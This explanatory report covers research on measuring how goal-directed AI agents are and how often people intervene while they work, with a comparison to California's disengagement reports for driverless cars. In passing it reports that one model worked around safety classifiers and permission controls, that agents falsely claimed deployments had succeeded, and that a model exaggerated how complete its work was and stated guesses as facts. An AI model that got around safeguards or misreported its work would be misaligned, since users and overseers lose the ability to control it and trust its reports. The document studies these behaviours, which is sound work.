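An agent can make far fewer mistakes by repeating its measurements. If two blocks are 9.0 and 8.5 cm tall, an agent that measures each once will put them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. If it measures each nine times and averages the results, that falls to about 11%.

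To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task by adding errors of that size to the true heights, picking the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recording the height of the resulting tower. The average over 10,000 repetitions was the height the model would reach if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the subtask.

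Three other tasks were similar. In one, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights.

In March and April 2025 the researchers ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

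The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Of the six causes of a correction, the cause here is fairly clearly unused ability, because the model had identified the remedy and nothing stopped it from taking more measurements.

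The goal-directedness score also differed from task success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to specification, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores on that task were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores on it, although no model did the task perfectly.

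Long conversations can make models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation.

The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the two-block task, and told it that its answer didn't matter in another. The first prompt improved its towers slightly and the second made them worse, but even the encouraged model performed far below its ability. A user who responds to careless work by telling the agent to try harder may therefore get only part of the improvement it is capable of.

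### What the score assumes

An agent that doesn't try hard on the subtasks either will seem less able than it is, which raises its score. If the weak agent in the example could really have reached 17 cm, its score would be 0.5 instead of 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks. That is plausible and fits their results, but an agent that deliberately did badly on both could still get a high score.

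The agent also has to understand how the parts fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Based on the logs, the models nearly always seem to have had the right approach, though on the tasks with two towers some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

A low score is weak evidence about any other goals the model may have. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and either goal would discourage it from taking a tenth measurement. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, which always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy. An agent may score 0.5 because it gives some weight to a goal that the user did not set.

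The experiments also left out reasoning models, because the ones the researchers tried often invented the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so the scores come from an earlier generation of models. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning removed the tendency to copy earlier mistakes, and it may have reduced this problem too.

The models kept roughly the same ranking across all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But every task took place in the same simple world of blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like goal-directedness to be measured on hundreds of tasks in many domains.

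### Fitting a goal to behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. The paper represents the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For each possible level of success, it constructs a model of behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

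In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts the right direction with probability 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

The figure for random guessing is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

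This score does not separate ability from effort. A keen mouse with a poor sense of smell and a half-hearted mouse with a good one might both choose correctly 80% of the time, and both would score 0.19. Everitt and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier measures in general, which they say often equate goal-directedness with performance.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, focus on goals that take foresight to reach. A reward is sparse if only a few situations earn it, so a system must often take many unrewarded steps to do well. Xu and Rivera propose a score that compares two likelihoods as a ratio: how likely the behaviour is if the system is near-optimal for a sparse reward, and how likely it is if the system is near-optimal for an ordinary one. If the two kinds of reward are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives the sparse kind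 a probability of 0.8 based on the behaviour, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The tests were preliminary. In toy worlds with ten states, a related classifier could distinguish behaviour computed to earn rewards from random behaviour, mainly by whether the system stayed in the same state. The researchers also trained some copies of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on one token (a word or part of a word) in each text and other copies on every token. A classifier that read the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But learning from one token is not much like working towards a distant reward. Agents that developers now train with reinforcement learning on long tasks would provide a better test.

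### Looking at what the agent represents

A wrong move can be reasonable if the agent has a mistaken picture of its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that picture. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, on mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole maze and made one move at a time.

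The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of its own position, the goal and the walls. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, so the reconstruction was imprecise, but even in the largest mazes it put the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position.

They then compared each move with the best moves on the true maze and on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true maze were right on the map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the most intricate mazes to 88.4% in fairly open ones. Someone who saw only the moves might attribute all of these errors to weak pursuit of the goal, but many may have come from competent pursuit with a faulty map.

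The evidence is only suggestive. With only four possible moves, some matches will be coincidences. Overall, the map accounted for 82.5% of the model's moves, slightly less than the true maze did (about 87%). Altering the model's internal activity in a single layer did not affect its moves, so the researchers have not shown that the model uses the map to navigate.

### Goal drift

Some agents begin with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The agent might be told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while news stories and emails pressed it to make more money. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers scored drift through inaction separately,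 based on unsuitable shares that the agent should have sold but kept.

The study tested four models from 2024. When the instructions simply stated a goal of maximising profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The scores fell significantly when the instructions also told the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

In a harder version, the researchers told agents to make money for a while and then return to reducing emissions. The agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right shares after the switch but kept many of the wrong ones it already held. The most likely cause is that the agents continued patterns from earlier in the conversation. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replaced replies, though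 most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, many took on its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

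In the longest of these tests, most models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested all new money accordingly. They failed to sell the low-emission shares that the older model had bought, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues calculate drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (share of money in the right investments − share in the wrong ones).

If 20% of the fund is in the right shares and 80% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.8. An agent can therefore name the right goal, make only correct purchases and still score close to the worst possible.

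This may not always reflect weak pursuit of the goal. In another test, GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions did not explicitly include existing holdings in the budget and stopped drifting when they did, so it seems to have lacked information. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all with the clearer instructions, so ambiguity explains their drift less well.

### Consistent and random errors

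Running an agent many times on the same task can show whether it keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical formula to split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when we average a model's answers over many attempts, and variance is the scatter of the answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance.

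Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, usually at least 30 times per question. The share of the models' error that was random grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, but difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. Longer attempts at the same question also had a larger random share, with little difference in accuracy.

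Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error, as the theory predicts, but an agent can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tests had clear right answers, and they warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train models on badly specified goals.

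Neither consistent nor random errors are enough to establish whether a model has a goal. A model that lacks an ability may fail the same way every time, which would count as bias even if it were pursuing exactly the right goal. A model with a steady goal can also fail randomly, like the basketball player who misses free throws. Random failures are evidence of some ability only if some of the attempts succeed, and the model that answers 8 or 12 is never right.

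### Scoring an agent that skips a check

These measures can give very different results for the same behaviour. Suppose a coding agent can run a test suite before it hands over its work, and that running the tests is worth 1 to the user and skipping them is worth 0. One agent never runs the tests, and another runs them with 80% probability. The table applies four of the measures to this decision.

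| Measure | Never runs the tests | Runs them 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Use of ability (Everitt and colleagues) | −1 | 0.6 |
| Fit to the user's goal (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Drift from normal behaviour (Arike and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Random share of error (Hägele and colleagues) | 0 | 0.8 |

Only the first row matches the ordinary judgement that the second agent pursues the user's goal better. An agent choosing at random would run the tests half the time, so the agent that never runs them does worse than chance and gets a negative score.

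That agent gets the highest possible score in the second row because an agent that reliably defeats a goal is as predictable as one that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when behaviour does worse than chance, which would change 0.69 to −0.69.

Both drift scores are zero because each agent behaves the same way with and without pressure. An agent that tested its work at first and later stopped would have a positive score. A measure of drift will therefore miss an agent that has been careless from the start.

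The last row is less informative than it looks. If an agent runs the tests with probability p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. The random share is then p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p, the rate at which the agent runs the tests. This share measures how dependable the agent is but adds no information about what it is pursuing.

The other two measures need more than one decision. Running tests takes time now but helps later, so regularly skipping them would look short-sighted, and Xu and Rivera's classifier might well give such an agent a lower score. A probe like Arghal and colleagues' could in principle show whether the agent represented its code as correct when it skipped the tests. If it did, it was overconfident. Handing over code that it represented as broken would be much stronger evidence that it was not pursuing what the user wanted. The maze experiment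 could not test this, because the model saw the whole maze and had nothing to check.

### Whether an agent that checks poorly has a goal

MacDermott and colleagues explain that, under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Arike and colleagues adopt the same stance to study a model's behaviour without making claims about what goes on inside it.

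By this standard, the agent that never runs its tests may well have a goal. Assuming that it wants correct code leads to poor predictions of its behaviour. Assuming that it wants to hand over something that looks finished leads to better ones, because an agent with that goal would skip the tests but find another way when a command fails. Its user will have to correct it often because its goal differs somewhat from the user's.

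Critics may find this too generous, since it can be convenient to describe a system as having a goal even when it is only repeating a habit. Everitt and colleagues summarise the stricter criteria that psychologists use. Goal-directed behaviour depends on the outcomes of actions, while a habit largely continues even when its outcome has lost its value. Someone with a goal also keeps to it, concentrates on relevant information and ignores distractions.

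A coding agent could face a similar test. If its user said that the test suite was broken and its results were meaningless, an agent that ran tests to get correct code would look for another check, while one that ran them out of habit would run them anyway. Running or skipping a check therefore doesn't prove whether an agent has a goal.

GPT-OSS-20B did well on some of these criteria and less well on others. When a locked door blocked its way through a maze, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs that Arghal and colleagues recorded, so it could take an indirect route when it needed one. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so even if picking up the key was a habit, the habit seems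 to have distracted it from a goal rather than taken the place of one.

Persistence is another common criterion. Psychologists sometimes measure it by how long people keep working on anagrams, some of which have no solution. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a 15-block tower that collapsed at a certain height, and recorded whether they started again. Except for the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main tasks. The researchers are more cautious about counting repeated measurements as persistence, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which an observer could easily mistake for determination.

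An agent can be persistent and flexible but still check its work badly, because a failed command usually produces an error message and a false claim in a report does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls to complete a user's task, and that it still fails to verify important claims.

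An agent like this meets the criteria of persistence and flexible means, at least for the goal of completing its task. Its poor checking suggests that it lacks some verification skills, or that getting the work right influences its behaviour less than getting it finished. Either way, its user has to keep correcting it, and its persistence can make the errors more serious, because it may do a lot of further work based on a claim it never checked.

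## Counting human interventions in real use

Companies that run agents can count from their logs how often people intervene. An intervention here is anything a person does to direct an agent while it works, including corrections, approvals, answers to the agent's questions and changes of plan. The count therefore depends on the person and the product as well as the agent, so a falling count may not mean that the agent has become more autonomous.

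### What goes into a count

Suppose that an agent makes E errors in a session. Its user notices a share n of them and steps in over a share w of those, and the agent asks Q questions. Leaving aside approvals and changes of plan,

interventions = E × n × w + Q.

In the examples below, the user acts on every error they notice, so w is 1.

| Session | Errors | Share noticed | Questions | Interventions |
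|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| Better agent, closer attention | 6 | 80% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Same agent, less attention | 10 | 30% | 0 | 3 |
| Better agent that asks questions | 6 | 50% | 3 | 6 |

In the second row, errors fall by 40% but the number of interventions barely changes. That number drops most when a user stops checking, and the only increase comes from an agent that has improved.

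Users can miss many flaws in an agent's work during real sessions. *SWE-chat* compares coding sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code (the code that the user kept) with sessions in which the user and agent shared the writing. Users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts in both, but an automatic scanner found that the agent-written commits introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared ones. Other differences between the projects may explain this gap, but the rate of objections did not reflect it.

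The number of interventions also depends on how willing users are to step in, because a user can fix or discard bad work without telling the agent. In *SWE-chat*, users left out about 30% of agent-written code when they committed their work. Some of that code was probably wrong, and a count of messages or interruptions would miss any wrong code that users deleted without comment.

Agents can also affect how many errors their users notice. Tang and colleagues found that visible misalignment per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that agents misreported their own work in a growing share of the episodes, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded. A user who believes such a claim has less reason to check it. Some of the fall could therefore come from errors that users missed and the study could not count.

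Even a perfect count of interventions would treat large and small ones alike. If one user clicks a single button in a 20-step task and another takes over after step 5 and finishes the job, each has intervened once, but the first user took 1 of the 20 steps and the second took 15. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records how many steps users take compared with the agent, as well as how often they take control, when they do so, and whether they hand control back.

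### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API data covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could see only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a command) and could not link them into sessions.

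A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users grew quickly.

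The rise in turn length was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition played a part, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people grant them. That is plausible, but turn length is only a rough measure of how much autonomy models can handle or how much people grant them. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a gain in ability could show up gradually if users take time to find harder work for a new model. We also can't compare turn lengths directly with time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person.

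The study's most useful finding is that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but also interrupt it more. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs changing.

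Experienced users therefore intervene more or less than new users depending on whether we count approvals. In a session of four turns with ten actions each, which is about average for Claude Code, a new user who approves every action gives 40 approvals and interrupts 0.2 times on average. An experienced user who has turned approvals off only interrupts, 0.36 times on average. With the same agent, the experienced user intervenes 99% less in total but interrupts 80% more.

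Experience may not be the whole cause. People who reach 750 sessions might have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

A program can also take over approvals from a person. The software developer Simon Willison thinks Claude Code's "auto mode" is better than constant requests for approval, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. A product that makes this change will record far fewer human interventions, though its agent still depends on an outside check.

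In the API data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Human involvement is therefore not a sign that Claude lacks ability, since editing a line is easier than writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

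Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall alone is weak evidence that Claude needed less correction, because staff may have caught fewer of its errors. If Claude made 6.75 errors per session throughout and staff went from catching 80% of them to 50%, interventions would fall from 5.4 to 3.4. The higher success rate makes that explanation less likely, since missing more errors should not improve results. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count is an average over sessions, so the two figures may describe largely different work.

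Claude also made most of the study's classifications, including which tasks had succeeded and how complex they were. The researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules, but they checked some classifications against internal data. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and the API sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Some of the riskiest actions were probably safety tests rather than real use. Most of the detailed evidence comes from software, where users can run the result to see if it works. People may supervise agents differently in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as writing it.

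### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other evidence about a problem | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
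| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions do not imply any mistake by Claude, because the person had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. The largest group of interruptions combines corrections with missing context, which have quite different implications for Claude's ability. Claude made 23% of its own stops to get access or approval, which people would have had to provide however good the work was.

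Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The company describes these stops as Claude limiting its own autonomy, and also as a form of agency.

In the Claude Code sessions from *SWE-chat*, an independent study, Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The developers in *SWE-chat* work on public projects and chose to share their logs, so they may not be typical. The two teams may also have distinguished clarifying questions from ordinary ends of turns differently. Until someone applies the same definition to both sets of logs, it is unclear whether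 Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it.

The measured rate of intervention depends on what counts as one, even within a single dataset. In *SWE-chat*, users either interrupted or objected afterwards for about half of all prompts, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions alone, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

### What later data add

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled who made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, with Claude making the rest.

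The study also found that the same product worked more independently for experts at a task than for novices. Claude took about five actions after each prompt from a novice and about 12 after each prompt from an expert, or about 20 prompts per 100 actions for novices and eight for experts. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and the model family. If people prompt one agent less often than another, the reason could easily be that its users are more expert.

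Experts also succeeded more often. There was clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or better. This may be because experts' prompts contain more of the information Claude needs. However, the classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the ratings partly depended on how the session went.

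OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its coding agent, Codex, gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. This shows how ambitious the requests were, but not how much help Codex needed to complete them.

### Autonomy as a design choice

If users and settings affect the count so much, we could instead describe how much user involvement a product requires. Feng and colleagues do this with five roles for the user. They illustrate each role with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

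| Level and role | What the user does | Interventions to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or code | Constant |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits a shared plan, does some tasks and can take over the agent's | Frequent |
| 3. Consultant | Comments on the plan and findings but cannot take over | When the agent seeks advice or the user has comments |
| 4. Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important choices | Only at obstacles and sign-offs |
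| 5. Observer | Reads a log and can only switch the agent off | Almost none |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row. At level 5, the user would make no corrections even if the report were full of invented references, because the design gives them no way to make any. A low count can therefore result from the product's design.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy independently of ability. Anthropic instead describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product produce together. The two positions are compatible if the developer sets the range of levels and the user chooses within it. Claude Code users do this when they turn off approvals, which moves the product from roughly level 3 or 4 towards level 5.

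The roles describe a design but do not show how much help an agent needs, so Feng and colleagues propose "assisted evaluations". An evaluator first runs the agent alone. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent reaches that rate. This is better than counting interventions in ordinary use because the agent gets a chance to succeed before anyone helps.

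But the result depends on the success rate the evaluator requires and on how good the helper is. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 91% with advice would rank at level 4 if the evaluator required 75%, but at level 3 if the evaluator required 90%. The test therefore measures ability as well as design, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two are separate. A capable agent whose developer makes it ask permission for everything could pass the first round, and so rank at level 5, if the evaluator removed that requirement.

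### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to score autonomy without running the agent at all. They examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and read the code that connects the language model to its tools and users. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

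- the actions it can take, from conversation only to running any code
- the environment it works in, from a restricted one to open access to the internet and the user's machine
- how its agents interact, from a fixed sequence to an exchange with no set end
- how often it consults a person
- how well a person can observe its work

AutoGen has a setting for whether an agent consults a person after every step, only when it is about to end, or never. Seven of the ten applications scored "higher" on this attribute, and eight scored "higher" on actions. Most developers had kept the framework's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has considerable influence over how much autonomy people grant.

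This method requires few resources and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent. Its results also don't depend on how many errors the agent makes or how many its users notice. But applying it consistently was harder than checking a list of settings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. In some applications, one agent consults a person while others work unsupervised in the background.

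The researchers also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. The answer may depend on which actions need approval, which a single setting does not show. The code also can't show whether the person reads the request before approving it, or how the agent behaves when it meets something unexpected. The scores leave out the model's abilities and the goals it pursues. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent, which would provide most of the evidence about corrections.

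### Lessons from driverless cars

California collected data on human interventions in self-driving cars for more than a decade before replacing the measure. From 2014, companies that tested these cars on its public roads had to file a yearly report listing every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, companies had to state where it happened, describe the cause in plain language, and say whether the driver, the car or someone else had initiated it. They also had to report how many miles each car had driven each month.

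Miles per disengagement depends on where a company tests and when it tells drivers to take over, as well as on how well the car drives. In the invented example below, Company A tests in a busy city and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, while Company B tests on quiet roads and tells its drivers to wait before taking over.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
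| Precautionary takeovers | 95 | 2 |
| Takeovers after a system failure | 5 | 8 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per system failure | 20,000 | 12,500 |

Company B's system failed more often than Company A's, and on easier roads, yet it recorded ten times as many miles per disengagement. Company A could raise its figure by telling its drivers to hesitate before taking over, but that would make its tests more dangerous.

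The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. They left out simulations, tests in other states and all driving under deployment permits, so a company's cars dropped out of the count once they moved from testing into regular service.

In April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules that replaced the old disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old definition mentioned only failures and safety, but judgements of what safety requires can differ, so a cautious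 company could count many more takeovers than a bold one.

The DMV still counts takeovers. A company must now report one when the test driver is responding to a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. It must also report crashes, sudden braking, driverless cars that get stuck, and miles driven. These other measures don't depend on a test driver's decision to step in, but companies still have to judge which takeovers followed a malfunction.

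Specific incidents can also matter more than any average. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

The same changes would improve counts for AI agents. A developer could record the cause of each intervention and the amount and difficulty of the work the agent did. It could also record harms discovered later, such as lost data or a change that someone had to reverse, whether or not the user stepped in. Agents' mistakes can also go unnoticed, which is mostly not a problem with test cars. A test driver's job is to watch the road, but an agent's user may be doing something else, and a mistake in code can go undetected for months.

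A developer could estimate how many errors users leave uncorrected by auditing a random sample of sessions. Suppose that users make 50 corrections in 100 sessions. Reviewers examine 20 of these sessions and find 25 errors, of which users had corrected 10, or 40%. The 100 sessions then contain about 125 errors. If a later audit finds that users make 40 corrections per 100 sessions and correct 80% of the errors, the total has fallen to about 50. Errors have then fallen by 60%, although corrections have fallen by only 20%. The reviewers will miss some errors too, so both totals are probably too low.

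## Dependence on people as evidence in risk thresholds

AI developers also use dependence on people as evidence about danger. Anthropic has concluded that its models cannot yet replace its researchers, mainly because its staff find the models still fall well short of them. This is reasonable evidence about replacement, but it shows much less about how fast research can go with a model's help or what harm the model could do.

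### How a capability threshold works

A developer sets a capability threshold by describing what a model would have to be able to do to make a particular kind of catastrophe plausible. It then tests each new model and judges whether it fits the description. If it does, the developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It publishes its judgement of each major new model in a system card and assesses all its models together in periodic risk reports.

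One way to show that a model is below a threshold is to show that it fails a task any model above the threshold could do. This works only if the model tried its best, had tools as good as any it will have in real use, and would need the ability the task tests to cause the harm. Passing the task does little to show that the model is above the threshold, because it may lack something else that the harm requires.

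A model's need for human help is therefore evidence that it falls short of a threshold only if the threshold is defined to exclude such help. The table lists the thresholds that Anthropic applied in September 2026 to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What people still do | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
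| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Most of the work | Treated as crossed |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for a scarce, world-class specialist | The rest of a well-resourced team's work | Not crossed |
| Cyberattacks, lower tier | Give meaningful help with known techniques | Provide input that large operations still need | Crossed |
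| Cyberattacks, upper tier | Run whole operations and develop new methods | Nothing | Not crossed, but getting closer |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Act autonomously and conceal it, to at least a moderate degree | Rely on the model and give it access | Applies |
| Automated research | Replace top research teams or dramatically speed them up | Nothing if replaced, possibly a lot if sped up | Not crossed |

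Mythos 5.1 meets three of these descriptions, all of which involve people. An amateur and a model that can make a weapon together are dangerous even if neither could make one alone.

### Why Anthropic thinks its models cannot replace researchers

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is substitution, meaning it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating research. Anthropic takes this to mean two years of progress in one year.

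Anthropic used to rely more on tests of specific research tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tests, so Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had a similar problem in June, when it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Even so, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, in open-ended research, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

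The experience of Anthropic's staff has become the most important evidence instead. They used Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It failed to verify important claims, stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored key instructions, kept trying actions that weren't working, and sometimes destroyed its own work.

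These failures are good evidence that the model could not have replaced the staff in September. But Anthropic notes that many of them concern the model's behaviour or alignment, and some look more like unused ability than missing ability. A model that presents an easily checked guess as a fact, for example, could presumably have checked it. The difference affects how long the conclusion will hold, because a missing ability may take a new generation of models to supply, whereas further training or an automatic check might quickly fix a habit of not checking.

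Anthropic supports the staff's impressions with an internal test called CoBench. A model gets the code, logs, internal messages and documents that existed at some past moment in the company's history. The model has to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much higher. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%, a little below Opus 5 and somewhat above Mythos 5.

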